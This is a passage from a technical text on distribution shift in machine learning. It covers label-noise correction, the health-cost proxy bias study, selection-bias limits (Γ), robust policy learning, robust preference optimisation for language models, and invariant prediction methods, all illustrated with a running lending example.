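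Negative losses can be a problem in large networks. With the logistic loss, a network that memorises its training data can lower the corrected loss without limit by assigning each recorded label a probability ever closer to 1. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests mixing the error matrix with the identity matrix, which represents error-free records, and inverting the mixture. This makes the correction less extreme but also incomplete. An equal mixture would halve the lender's assumed error rates and put the estimated default rate of L customers at 41%, so the lender would go back to accepting them.

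Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods on six standard datasets by flipping labels at random. When they flipped 20% of each class, logistic regression with the corrected loss was right on 70% to 88% of cases. When they flipped 40%, the results were much weaker. On four of the six datasets, covering breast cancer, diabetes, credit and heart disease, accuracy was within about 3 points of always predicting the more common class.

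They chose the assumed error rates by checking accuracy on other faulty labels. This is risky when misses and false alarms differ in frequency, because measuring accuracy on the lender's own faulty records favours lending to everyone. They also report that assuming the wrong error rates did little harm, but they tested this only where the two true rates were equal, and the 50% threshold needs no correction in that case.

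More recent work still depends on the error rates. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) corrects the training objective so that training on noisy labels produces the same network as training on clean data would, assuming the error rates add up to less than 1 and the developer has estimated them correctly.

### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to estimate the error rates is an audit. Suppose the lender checks what really happened with 250 randomly chosen loans. About 88 of the customers will have defaulted, so the estimated miss rate will have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Even if the lender knows α exactly, a miss rate anywhere between 40% and 60% puts the default rate of L customers between 49% and 77%, which is too wide a range to decide whether to refuse them.

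The lender can also use the same audit to estimate the default rate among L customers directly from the roughly 125 it includes, with a margin of error of only 9 points. With only two groups, the lender would do better to use the audited labels as they are. Correcting the old records is worthwhile when there are many features and the same two error rates apply throughout, because a small audit can then improve many records.

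A second record of the same loans, perhaps from a credit bureau, can sometimes replace the audit. For each group, the lender counts how often both records show a default, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. Two groups give six frequencies, enough to solve for six unknowns: a default rate for each group and two error rates for each record. This works if the groups have different default rates, each record's error rates are the same in both groups and add up to less than 1, and the two records' errors are independent. If both records miss the same defaults, the lender will underestimate their error rates.

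*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses anchors, which are cases or averages whose true rate is known from other sources. The recorded default rate is α among customers who are certain never to default and 1 − β among those who are certain to default. A known overall default rate gives one equation linking α and β. Any two of these three facts are enough to find α and β. For instance, if the lender knows that α is 5% and that 35% of all customers really default, the recorded overall rate of 20.75% implies that 1 − α − β = (20.75% − 5%)/35% = 0.45, so β is 50%.

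A false anchor distorts every corrected rate. Guerdan and colleagues showed this with data on 12,994 people from Oregon's 2008 health insurance lottery, which they used to predict who would have a diagnosis of a chronic condition within a year. They flipped labels at known rates and tested whether the method could recover those rates. It worked well when it relied on a known average and on people at almost no risk. It worked poorly when it assumed that somebody was certain to have a diagnosis, because the highest predicted probability was about 85%. If the lender made a mistake of this size, it would divide all its corrected default rates by 0.85, so 60% would become 71%. The lender could not detect the mistake from its faulty records, because the anchor is a claim about the true labels.

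### Error rates that differ between cases

Correcting with an average error rate can be worse than not correcting at all. In the first section's example, the new country's payment system missed a third of H customers' repayments and none of L customers'. The recorded default rates are then 40% for H and 60% for L, which still lead to the right decisions. The system wrongly records 23% of all repayers as defaulters. If the lender applies this figure to both groups, the corrected rates are 22% and 48%, and it starts lending to L customers.

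The formula still works when the error rates depend on X if we replace α and β with α(x) and β(x), as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes the loss correction with a separate error matrix for each case. These matrices are hard to determine. If the error rates can vary freely, many different true relationships fit the same records, and we can at most bound the true rates by assuming a limit on the errors.

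Menon and colleagues also identify cases where no correction is necessary. Suppose that for customers with features x, the records flip defaults and repayments equally often, with a probability f(x) below 50%. Flipping then pulls every recorded default rate towards 50% but never past it. A sufficiently flexible model that refuses customers above 50% therefore makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels, even if f(x) varies between customers. For any other threshold c, the lender needs to know f(x), because the matching threshold on the recorded rate is c + f(x)(1 − 2c). For example, refusing customers above a 20% default rate requires a recorded threshold of 26% where f(x) is 10%, and 38% where it is 30%.

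Menon and colleagues give conditions under which faulty labels preserve the order of customers by risk, which is enough if the lender only wants to rank them. Roughly, labeling mistakes have to be most common in the cases that are hardest to classify. They consider this reasonable when people assign the labels.

### Health costs as a label for illness

The best-documented proxy label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that selects patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The tool uses a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their costs the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered those between the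 55th and 97th.

The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the tool's scores with later costs and with health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions and readings such as blood pressure and blood sugar. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

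This happened because the link between cost and illness differed by race. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients had medical costs $1,801 lower per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to how patients and doctors interact, including lower trust. To measure the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

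They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

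Each model did best on its own label, but the losses on the other labels were fairly small compared with the change in who qualified. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have thought that the choice of label did not matter.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The original tool already predicted cost well, so neither more cost data nor training for the worst-case mix of patients would have fixed it.

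The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a patient needs access to a doctor to get a diagnosis. The blood pressure and laboratory results make the finding more convincing because they show that, at the same score, Black patients also had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

### When the decision changes the record

Extra care can change both a patient's health and their costs. Guerdan and colleagues examined this using a synthetic dataset released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They split both cost and number of chronic conditions into high and low at the 55th percentile, and treated high cost as an imperfect indicator of high illness. In the whole population, the false-alarm rate (high cost despite low illness) was 37% and the miss rate (low cost despite high illness) was 38%. Among the 452 patients in the programme, the rates were 64% and 13%. Closer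 supervision would explain this difference, because it raises costs at any level of illness. But enrolment was not random, so other differences between the patients could also contribute.

Using the population's error rates for enrolled patients can give impossible results. If half of a group of enrolled patients are very ill, about 76% will have high costs. Putting this figure into the inverse formula with the population's error rates gives an estimated illness rate of about 154%.

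Guerdan and colleagues therefore estimate error rates separately for people who received a treatment and people who didn't. To predict what would happen without treatment, for example, they train only on untreated people. They use the corrected loss and give more weight to people whose features made treatment likely, because the untreated group contains too few of them. This assumes that the recorded features account for everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome, and that everyone had some chance of either decision.

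They tested the method on simulated data with 60,000 cases. All the models in the table accounted for treatment, and the figures are their accuracy on the true outcome without treatment.

| Misses / false alarms | No label correction | Corrected with estimated rates | Corrected with true rates | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 0% | 51.4% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| 30% / 10% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
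| 20% / 20% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| 10% / 30% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 74.3% | 76.8% |
| 0% / 40% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% |

With the true error rates, the correction helped whenever misses and false alarms differed in frequency. With estimated rates, it helped substantially only when the records missed 40% of positive cases and raised no false alarms. It gained less than 3 points in two other cases and made results worse in the remaining two. The anchors were exactly right in this simulation, so false assumptions about them cannot explain the losses. If the two kinds of error are about equally common and only the decision matters, leaving the labels alone may be better.

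### Features recorded differently

When two settings use different units or categories, a conversion table may be enough. If the home market records monthly top-ups and the new one records weekly top-ups in another currency, the lender can convert the amounts, and the old repayment rates apply again. The lender has to know both conventions but does not need new repayment records.

Conversion fails when the new system loses information. Suppose it misses top-ups bought from street sellers, so a third of H customers appear as L. If the new market has equal numbers of true H and L customers, a quarter of those recorded as L are really H. The recorded L group then repays at 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 90% = 52.5%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Lending only to recorded H customers is now the wrong decision in 38% of cases, compared with 35% for lending to everyone.

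The lender cannot tell which of the recorded L customers are really H, but it can introduce the same error into its home data by relabeling a random third of its H records as L. Retraining on this data gives the 52.5% rate and the right decision. This assumes that the new system records H customers as L equally often whether they are good or bad payers.

The lender also has to match the true mix of customers before relabelling. If only 20% of the new customers were really H, the recorded L group would repay at about 44%, and the lender should refuse that group. A change in the true mix therefore changes P(Y|X) when the features are faulty, though it would be a harmless covariate shift if they were accurate.

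A model's predictions can also become faulty measurements when researchers use them as variables in later studies. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers often do this, and that errors arise when the new data come from a different period or platform than the training data.

Their main example shows how a change in customers can look like a change in measurement. An American online retailer trained a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year, using data on customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" offer, when no earlier promotion had exceeded 20%. Larger emailed discounts had been associated with more customers leaving before the campaign, but were associated with fewer leaving among those who joined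 between October 2013 and February 2014.

The retailer may have recorded every discount correctly, in which case there are no error rates to invert. It can check for a measurement difference by running the old and new recording systems on the same customers. If both systems produce the same records but the feature-label relationship still differs between the two periods, correcting the records will not remove the difference.

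## Limiting how far the relationship may move

If the old and new records measure the same things and customers still repay at different rates, there is nothing to convert. The lender may still be confident that the rates have not changed drastically. It can use that belief in min-max training by limiting how far P(Y|X) may move, while either leaving the mix of customers free or setting it to the known mix.

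### A limit on hidden selection

Sahoo and colleagues express the limit as a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1. They treat the training data as a selected sample of the target population, where s = 1 marks the selected cases, and assume that

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{P(s=1\mid X=x,Y=y)}{P(s=1\mid X=x)}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

Selection into the data may depend on the features to any extent, but among cases with the same features, those with a given outcome must be between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely to be selected as the average case. Sahoo and colleagues call this conditional Γ-biased sampling.

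In the first section's example, branch staff lent to L customers only if they had steady jobs. They accepted 25% of L customers overall, but 53% of those who would have repaid and 6.25% of those who would have defaulted. Dividing the last two rates by the overall rate gives 2.1 and 0.25, so a set has to allow Γ = 4 to cover this selection.

The first section's formula for selected data turns this into a limit on the relationship. With P for the training distribution and Q for the target,

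$$\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x)}=\frac{P(s=1\mid x)}{P(s=1\mid x,y)}\in\Big[\frac1\Gamma,\Gamma\Big].$$

With two labels, the limit applies to defaults and repayments at once. If a group's default rate is p in training, its rate q in the target setting must satisfy

$$\max\Big\{\frac p\Gamma,\;1-\Gamma(1-p)\Big\}\;\le\; q\;\le\;\min\Big\{\Gamma p,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\Gamma}\Big\}.$$

At Γ = 1, each group's default rate is fixed, so only covariate shift remains. The limit also covers changes not caused by selection, such as a recession. Sahoo and colleagues prove that any target distribution within these ratios could have produced the training data through selection of this kind, as long as no feature value is too much more common in training than in the target. As with the f-divergence reweighting sets, however, a group with no defaults in training has none in any market in the set.

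### Training against the worst relationship

Once a model has made its prediction for cases with features x, the adversary does the most damage by multiplying the probability of the outcomes with the highest losses by Γ and dividing the probability of the others by Γ. For the new probabilities to add up to 1, the first group must have an original probability of 1/(Γ + 1). With Γ = 2, for example, the adversary doubles the probability of the worst third of outcomes and halves the probability of the rest.

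Training therefore has to find the loss that separates the worst outcomes from the others. Sahoo and colleagues do this with a second function, a(x), and the Rockafellar–Uryasev loss, named after two researchers who used the same device for financial risk:

$$\ell_\Gamma=\frac1\Gamma\,\ell(f(x),y)+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)a(x)+\Big(\Gamma-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\max\{0,\;\ell(f(x),y)-a(x)\}.$$

The developer minimises the average of this loss over the ordinary training data, fitting f and a together, for example as two neural networks. At the minimum, a(x) is the separating loss and the average equals the worst-case loss. The problem is convex in the two outputs if the original loss is convex in the prediction. Under smoothness conditions, the fitted functions converge about as fast as in ordinary regression.

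The solution does not depend on the target mix of features, because the adversary's limit applies to each x separately. The model can therefore minimise the worst-case loss at each x independently, at least for feature values seen in training. A flexible model needs no reweighting under covariate shift for the same reason. The guarantee still depends on the mix, because some feature values have higher worst-case losses than others.

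A restricted model, such as a linear one, again needs the weights q(x)/p(x), so the developer must know the target mix. The function a(x) must stay flexible even if f is simple.

### What a joint limit protects instead

Sahoo and colleagues use a small example to show why it matters that the limit is conditional. A feature X is 1 in three quarters of cases and 0 in the rest. The outcome is 10 or −10 when X = 1, and 4 or −4 when X = 0. In both groups, two thirds of the outcomes are positive. A model trained in the ordinary way with squared error predicts the average for each group, which is 3.33 when X = 1 and 1.33 when X = 0.

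Someone who suspects that the data contain too many positive outcomes would want to move both predictions towards zero, and the conditional limit does this. The adversary lowers the share of positive outcomes to 1 − Γ/3, so the prediction for each group is its positive outcome multiplied by 1 − 2Γ/3. The prediction shrinks as Γ grows, until it reaches zero at Γ = 1.5.

A joint limit replaces P(s = 1 | x) in the definition with the overall selection rate P(s = 1), so the adversary can also change the mix of X. The two versions give these predictions:

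| Γ | Conditional, X = 0 | Conditional, X = 1 | Joint, X = 0 | Joint, X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Errors are larger when X = 1, so the joint adversary moves as much probability as it can from X = 0 to X = 1. It reduces the probability of both outcomes at X = 0 by the same factor, so their ratio and the prediction there don't change. Above Γ = 1.43, the model predicts a lower outcome for X = 1 than for X = 0, although the two groups differ only in scale. The adversary uses much of its freedom to change the distribution of X, which the model can already adjust for because X is observed.

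### When the limit changes a decision

The table shows the conditional limit applied to the lender, with equal numbers of H and L customers. The last column is based on the assumption that the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default.

| Γ | Default rate of H | Repayment rate of L | Worst-case error of "lend to H only" | Worst-case profit per H loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 0.40 |
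| 1.25 | 8–12.5% | 32–50% | 31% | 0.25 |
| 1.67 | 6–17% | 24–64% | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | 3–30% | 13–80% | 55% | −0.80 |
| 6 | 2–60% | 7–90% | 75% | −2.60 |

With these payoffs, lending is worthwhile while the default rate is below one in six. H customers start at 10%, and the limit lets their rate rise to 10% × Γ, so the min-max rule still lends to them until Γ reaches 1.67. Above that, it refuses everyone.

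Suppose both kinds of mistake count equally and a decision is wrong for a share e of a group in training. Its worst-case error in that group is the smaller of Γe and 1 − (1 − e)/Γ. Both rise with e, so the decision with fewer mistakes in training also has the lower worst-case error, whatever Γ is. This is the ranking result of Hu and colleagues, applied within each group. When payoffs are in money, the training and worst-case rankings can differ, because refusing a customer brings in zero at any default rate and the adversary can reduce only the payoff from lending.

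Without a lottery, "lend to H only" remains the best rule even at Γ = 6, the smallest value that includes the reversed market of the first section, but it then guarantees only that the error is at most 75%. With a lottery, the lender should toss a coin for any group whose repayment rate could be 50%. A 50% rate becomes possible at Γ = 1.25 for L customers and Γ = 5 for H customers, so by Γ = 6 the lender tosses a coin for everyone.

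### Hidden groups, hospital stays and a health survey

In a simulation, Sahoo and colleagues gave each case a hidden type that strongly affected its outcome. One type made up 20% of the training data, and its share in the target setting varied. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Share of the hidden type in the target | 10% | 20% (as in training) | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.9 | 10.5 | 20.9 | 34.9 |
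| Conditional limit, Γ = 2 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 17.0 | 24.0 |
| Conditional limit, Γ = 8 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Training on target data | 6.3 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 6.3 |

A limit of Γ = 8 is enough to cover even the 90% case. Training with this limit nearly halves the error there but raises it by about a third if nothing changes. The robust model also nearly matches a model trained on target data when the two types are equally common, because a compromise between them is then the right answer. At 90%, its error is still almost three times that of a model trained on target data.

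The June 2026 version of the paper includes two further experiments that use real records. In the first, models predict how long patients stay in intensive care at a Boston hospital, using basic demographic data and measurements from their first 24 hours. Sahoo and colleagues kept stays of up to ten days and drew biased training sets of 7,045 patients, using weights based on the distribution of stays. They tested the models on 7,829 patients.

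The second trains on the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, an online US survey with a response rate of 2–10%, and predicts a score for anxiety and depression. Earlier researchers had found the survey's estimates of these conditions implausibly high, and suspected that its respondents differ psychologically from other people in ways it does not record. The target is a telephone survey with a much higher response rate. The data included 403,636 training cases, 423,807 target cases and 44 features describing the respondents and the states they lived in.

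In both experiments, the conditional limit gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the training population and on the target population than the joint limit. The survey experiment is the harder test, because nobody designed its bias to fit the method. However, its two surveys measure mental health differently, so Sahoo and colleagues converted one measure into the other using 2018 telephone interviews from Guam, Oregon, Tennessee and Ohio, where respondents had answered both sets of questions. If that conversion did not hold nationwide in 2021, some of the apparent error comes from the difference in measurement.

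### Limiting the average change

Γ limits the change in every outcome's probability. A limit on the KL divergence of P(Y|X) restricts the average change across outcomes, so the probability of a rare outcome can change by a larger factor. For H customers, a KL radius of 0.021 allows the same maximum default rate as Γ = 1.67, about 17%. For a group with a 1% default rate, the same radius allows a rate of up to 3.6%, while Γ = 1.67 allows only up to 1.7%.

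Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, use this limit to choose policies. A policy picks an action for each person, such as one of several treatments, and Y is the resulting reward. They keep P(X) fixed and look for the policy π with the highest worst-case average reward,

$$V_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\Big[\inf_{\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y|X}\|P_{Y|X})\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y(\pi(X))\mid X\big]\Big].$$

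The difficulty is that past records show only the reward of the action somebody took. For a given x and action, the worst-case reward equals

$$\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-Y/\alpha}\mid X=x\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\},$$

which involves only the training distribution. Wang and colleagues rewrite this as a loss with two functions of x to fit, and estimate a policy's value in stages:

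1. Split the records into at least three parts.
2. On one part, estimate how often past decision-makers chose each action for given features, and fit the two functions for each action.
3. On another part, train a regression to predict the fitted loss from the features.
4. On a third part, average the regression's predictions. Correct them using the records where the policy would have chosen the action actually taken, giving more weight to actions that were rare in the past.
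5. Rotate the parts, average the results, and choose the policy with the best estimate.

The estimator is doubly robust, which means that the errors of the regression and of the estimated action frequencies multiply, so the value estimate can still be precise when both converge fairly slowly. The gap between the chosen policy and the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on n. These results assume that the recorded features account for past choices and that every action had some chance of being chosen.

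Wang and colleagues compared their method with one that allows joint shifts, using simulated data with five features and three actions. With 19,500 training cases, it had the higher worst-case value at every radius:

| Radius δ | Conditional method | Joint method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

These values measure exactly what the conditional method maximises. In another test, Wang and colleagues randomly changed the reward distributions in 100 test sets, at a distance of 0.1, and took the lowest average reward. The conditional method scored 0.217 and the joint method 0.202, a much smaller advantage. The conditional method also had higher worst-case values on records from a French experiment. The task there was to assign unemployed people to public or private counselling, and the reward was a job within six months.

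### When the label is a human preference

The same problem arises in training language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to a prompt, each labelled with the response a judge preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to a reference version of the model. The prompt and the two responses are the features, so P(Y|X) is the probability that a judge prefers the first response. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) note that preferences differ between regions and groups and change with culture, while the training data stay the same. They therefore train DPO for the worst case within KL and Wasserstein sets.

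Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that sets around the whole joint distribution also protect against very unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, limits only the preference. If a share q of judges prefer the first response, the adversary may choose any share p with

$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q).$$

The worst case always lowers the share of judges who prefer the response the model favours, so it has a simple formula. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 70%, a model that favours the first response is trained as if only 55.5% of judges preferred it. This has the same effect as a penalty on confidence that is largest for pairs that divide the judges most evenly.

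The formula implies that a fully flexible model would treat every pair with q between about 35% and 65% as a tie and become less confident about most others, but would never reverse a preference. The same limit applied to the lender with equal error costs. If each pair has only one judge, q is 0 or 1, so the adversary cannot move it and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. For that case, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values.

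The DPO-PRO experiments used UltraFeedback, a collection of 60,000 pairs. A second model supplied the true preferences, and the experiments simulated a change by flipping a share of the training labels. The figures show how often the second model scored the trained model's response above the preferred response in the data. DrDPO is an earlier method with a joint set.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
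|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO performs best on this measure at every noise level, but in their figures both other methods do better when 30% of labels are flipped. DPO-PRO's clearest gain comes when 60% are flipped, where the training data on balance favour the wrong response. All training preferences then lie between 40% and 60%, so an ideal model with ρ = 0.1 would treat every pair as a tie and stay with the reference model. It would do better by ignoring the misleading data, but it would not learn what people now prefer.

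A second task was to write rules for choosing which mothers an Indian health programme should call. With clean labels, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. Robustness alone cannot explain why DPO-PRO's win rate rose so much when the labels got worse, so these win rates probably depend heavily on chance or on details of the set-up.

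*TPO* (2026) separates shifts in the groups of users, in the prompts within a group, and in the preferences for given responses. When the group is known, only the last shift changes P(Y|X). The method puts all three into one layered uncertainty set, which helps when a developer cannot rule out the first two.

### Choosing the limit

No amount of training data can determine Γ, because the data contain only the selected cases. Sahoo and colleagues call having to choose Γ a key limitation of their work, and Wang and colleagues say the same about δ. Choosing Γ by testing the model on held-back training data would favour Γ = 1, because protection against shift only lowers accuracy on that data.

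One way to choose Γ is to measure how much the recorded features have moved. Sahoo and colleagues suggest treating each feature in turn as the outcome and comparing its distribution, given the other features, between training and target. Suppose 40% of H customers at home are under 30, compared with 55% in the new market. The ratios are 55/40 = 1.38 for the young and 45/60 = 0.75 for the others, so the smallest Γ that covers the change in age is 1.38. The developer repeats this for every feature, ignoring the most extreme 1% of ratios at each end, and uses the highest of the resulting Γs or a high quantile of them. The method requires unlabelled target cases and assumes that repayment has moved no more than the recorded features.

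Past shifts are more direct evidence. With labelled data from two hospitals, one can check which values of Γ let a model from each hospital work well in the other. The lender could do the same with two markets it already serves. If the share of L customers with steady jobs rises from a quarter to three quarters, as in the first section, their default rate falls from 60% to 30%, which requires Γ = 2. A change in one unrecorded variable can therefore push the required Γ above 1.67, where lending to H customers stops being safe.

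Instead of choosing Γ, the lender can also report the breakdown value, which is the smallest Γ at which the decision changes. Here it is 1.67, which corresponds to a default rate of 17% among H customers. A loan officer may have no opinion about Γ but can say whether that default rate would be surprising. The decisions with the lowest breakdown values most need new repayment records. A group with a 2% default rate has a breakdown value of 8.3, and one with a 15% rate has a value of 1.1. Breakdown values have sampling error too. If the 10% rate comes from 500 H customers, the value could be anywhere between about 1.3 and 2.3.

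Conditional limits avoid the unnecessary caution of joint limits, but they can still be too cautious. In the worst case, every group changes against the lender at once, whereas the change from California to Puerto Rico was concentrated in certain occupations. A single Γ also has to be large enough for the group that changes most. With a flexible model, the problem can be solved separately for each group, so the lender could set a higher limit for H customers than for L customers if it had reason to trust the H customers' rate less.

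The lending decision also depends on the criterion. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Sahoo, 2023) considers both maximising the worst-case payoff and minimising the worst-case regret. Regret counts the profit that the lender gives up by refusing good customers. At Γ = 2, lending to H customers could lose 0.20 per customer, while refusing them could forgo 0.70. A lender that minimises worst-case regret without randomising therefore keeps lending to them until Γ = 3, where both figures are 0.80.

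Protection against hidden selection can also increase the effect of recording errors, because it gives extra weight to cases with large losses, which may be more common in the target setting. Methods for corrupted data give such cases less weight because they may be mistakes. If the lender's records wrongly flag 5% of repayers as defaulters and miss no defaults, a recorded default rate of 10% means a true rate of 5.3%, and the breakdown value is 3.2 instead of 1.67. The lender should therefore correct its labels before deciding how far the relationship might move.

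## Using several environments to find a relationship that holds

A limit such as Γ restricts how far repayment rates may move, but it does not identify which ones will. A lender with records from several markets can get some evidence about this by comparing which relationships between features and repayment differed across those markets and which stayed the same. Each market is an environment, meaning a training setting with its own distribution.

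Suppose the lender now records whether customers have steady jobs as well as how much airtime they buy. It has records from markets A and B, which it has served, but none from the new market it is about to enter. In each market, half of customers have steady jobs and half repay. Customers with high top-ups tend to repay in A and B but tend to default in the new market.

| Customers | Repay in A | Repay in B | Repay in the new market |
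|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| No steady job | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| High top-ups | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Low top-ups | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Steady job, high top-ups | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| Steady job, low top-ups | 25% | 43% | 96% |
| No steady job, high top-ups | 75% | 57% | 4% |
| No steady job, low top-ups | 4% | 8% | 75% |

The last four rows give P(Y|X) for both features together, and it changes from market to market, so this is concept drift. The repayment rate given employment alone does not change. Invariance methods assume that some selection or transformation of the features, φ(X), always has this property:

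$$P_e(Y\mid\varphi(X)=z)=P_{e'}(Y\mid\varphi(X)=z)\quad\text{for all environments } e,e',\text{ including unseen ones.}$$

The drift may be as large as it likes, provided that it affects only the information that φ discards.

A rule that lends based on top-ups is wrong in 10% of cases in market A, 20% in market B and 90% in the new market. A rule based on jobs is wrong in 25% of cases in every market. Ordinary training on the pooled records (ERM) picks the top-up rule. So does worst-case training over A and B, because the top-up rule's highest error in those markets is 20%, which is below 25%. If the uncertainty set contained every possible link between top-ups and repayment, worst-case training would pick the jobs rule, because no rule can guarantee an error below 25%. Invariance methods are meant to provide the benefit of that much larger set using only a few environments.

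The lender gets this protection by ignoring top-ups, which would lower its accuracy by 15 points if the new market turned out to be like A. To limit such losses, anchor regression and work on partly identified risk offer options between using a feature fully and dropping it.

### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) derives invariance from causation. If a fixed mechanism produces the label from its direct causes, the distribution of the label given all those causes stays the same when anything else changes. Leaving out a cause can break this invariance, as it did in the first section when the lender had not recorded who had a steady job.

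Their method, invariant causal prediction, works backwards from this property:

1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a regression to the pooled data and test whether its errors have the same distribution in every environment. Reject the subset if they differ significantly.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that survives.

At a 5% significance level, there is at least a 95% chance that all the features the method keeps are true causes. This is because the test rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, and when that set is not rejected, any feature that appears in every remaining subset must belong to it.

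For the lender, the test rejects top-ups, whether alone or combined with jobs. Jobs alone pass, but so does the empty set, because half of all customers repay in both markets. No feature belongs to every subset that passes, so the method identifies no causes. The method can find the causes only if they differ between environments. A third market where 70% of customers have steady jobs, and 60% therefore repay, would eliminate the empty set and leave jobs as the answer.

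Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in ordinary conditions, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passed. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, but the method selects it only if every other set that passes also contains it.

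The method is cautious, which suits a scientist looking for causes better than a lender who needs a prediction. It also becomes slow with many features, since the number of subsets doubles with each one and exceeds a billion with 30. Peters and colleagues show that a single dataset can be split into environments using a variable that the label does not influence, such as the date of a loan application. Splitting on the outcome, or on something that follows from it, would destroy the relationship that the lender wants to find.

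### Making one classifier best everywhere

Testing subsets makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn the transformation φ, for instance with a neural network. They look for a φ such that the same classifier w, applied to φ(X), is the best one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\varphi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

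This is a bilevel problem. Each candidate φ brings a further minimisation in every environment, to check that nobody could improve on w by training there alone. That is too slow for large networks, so the practical version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets φ produce the prediction itself, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\varphi\sum_e\Big[R_e(\varphi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

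The gradient is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. If repayment is coded as 1 and default as −1, and the loss is half the squared error, a model that uses only top-ups minimizes its loss on the pooled data by predicting 0.7 for high top-ups and −0.7 for low ones. The best predictions would be ±0.8 in A and ±0.6 in B, so the gradients are −0.07 in A and 0.07 in B. A model that predicts ±0.5 according to jobs has a gradient of zero in both markets. Its total loss is 0.75, against 0.51 for the top-up model, so it has the lower objective only when λ is above about 25.

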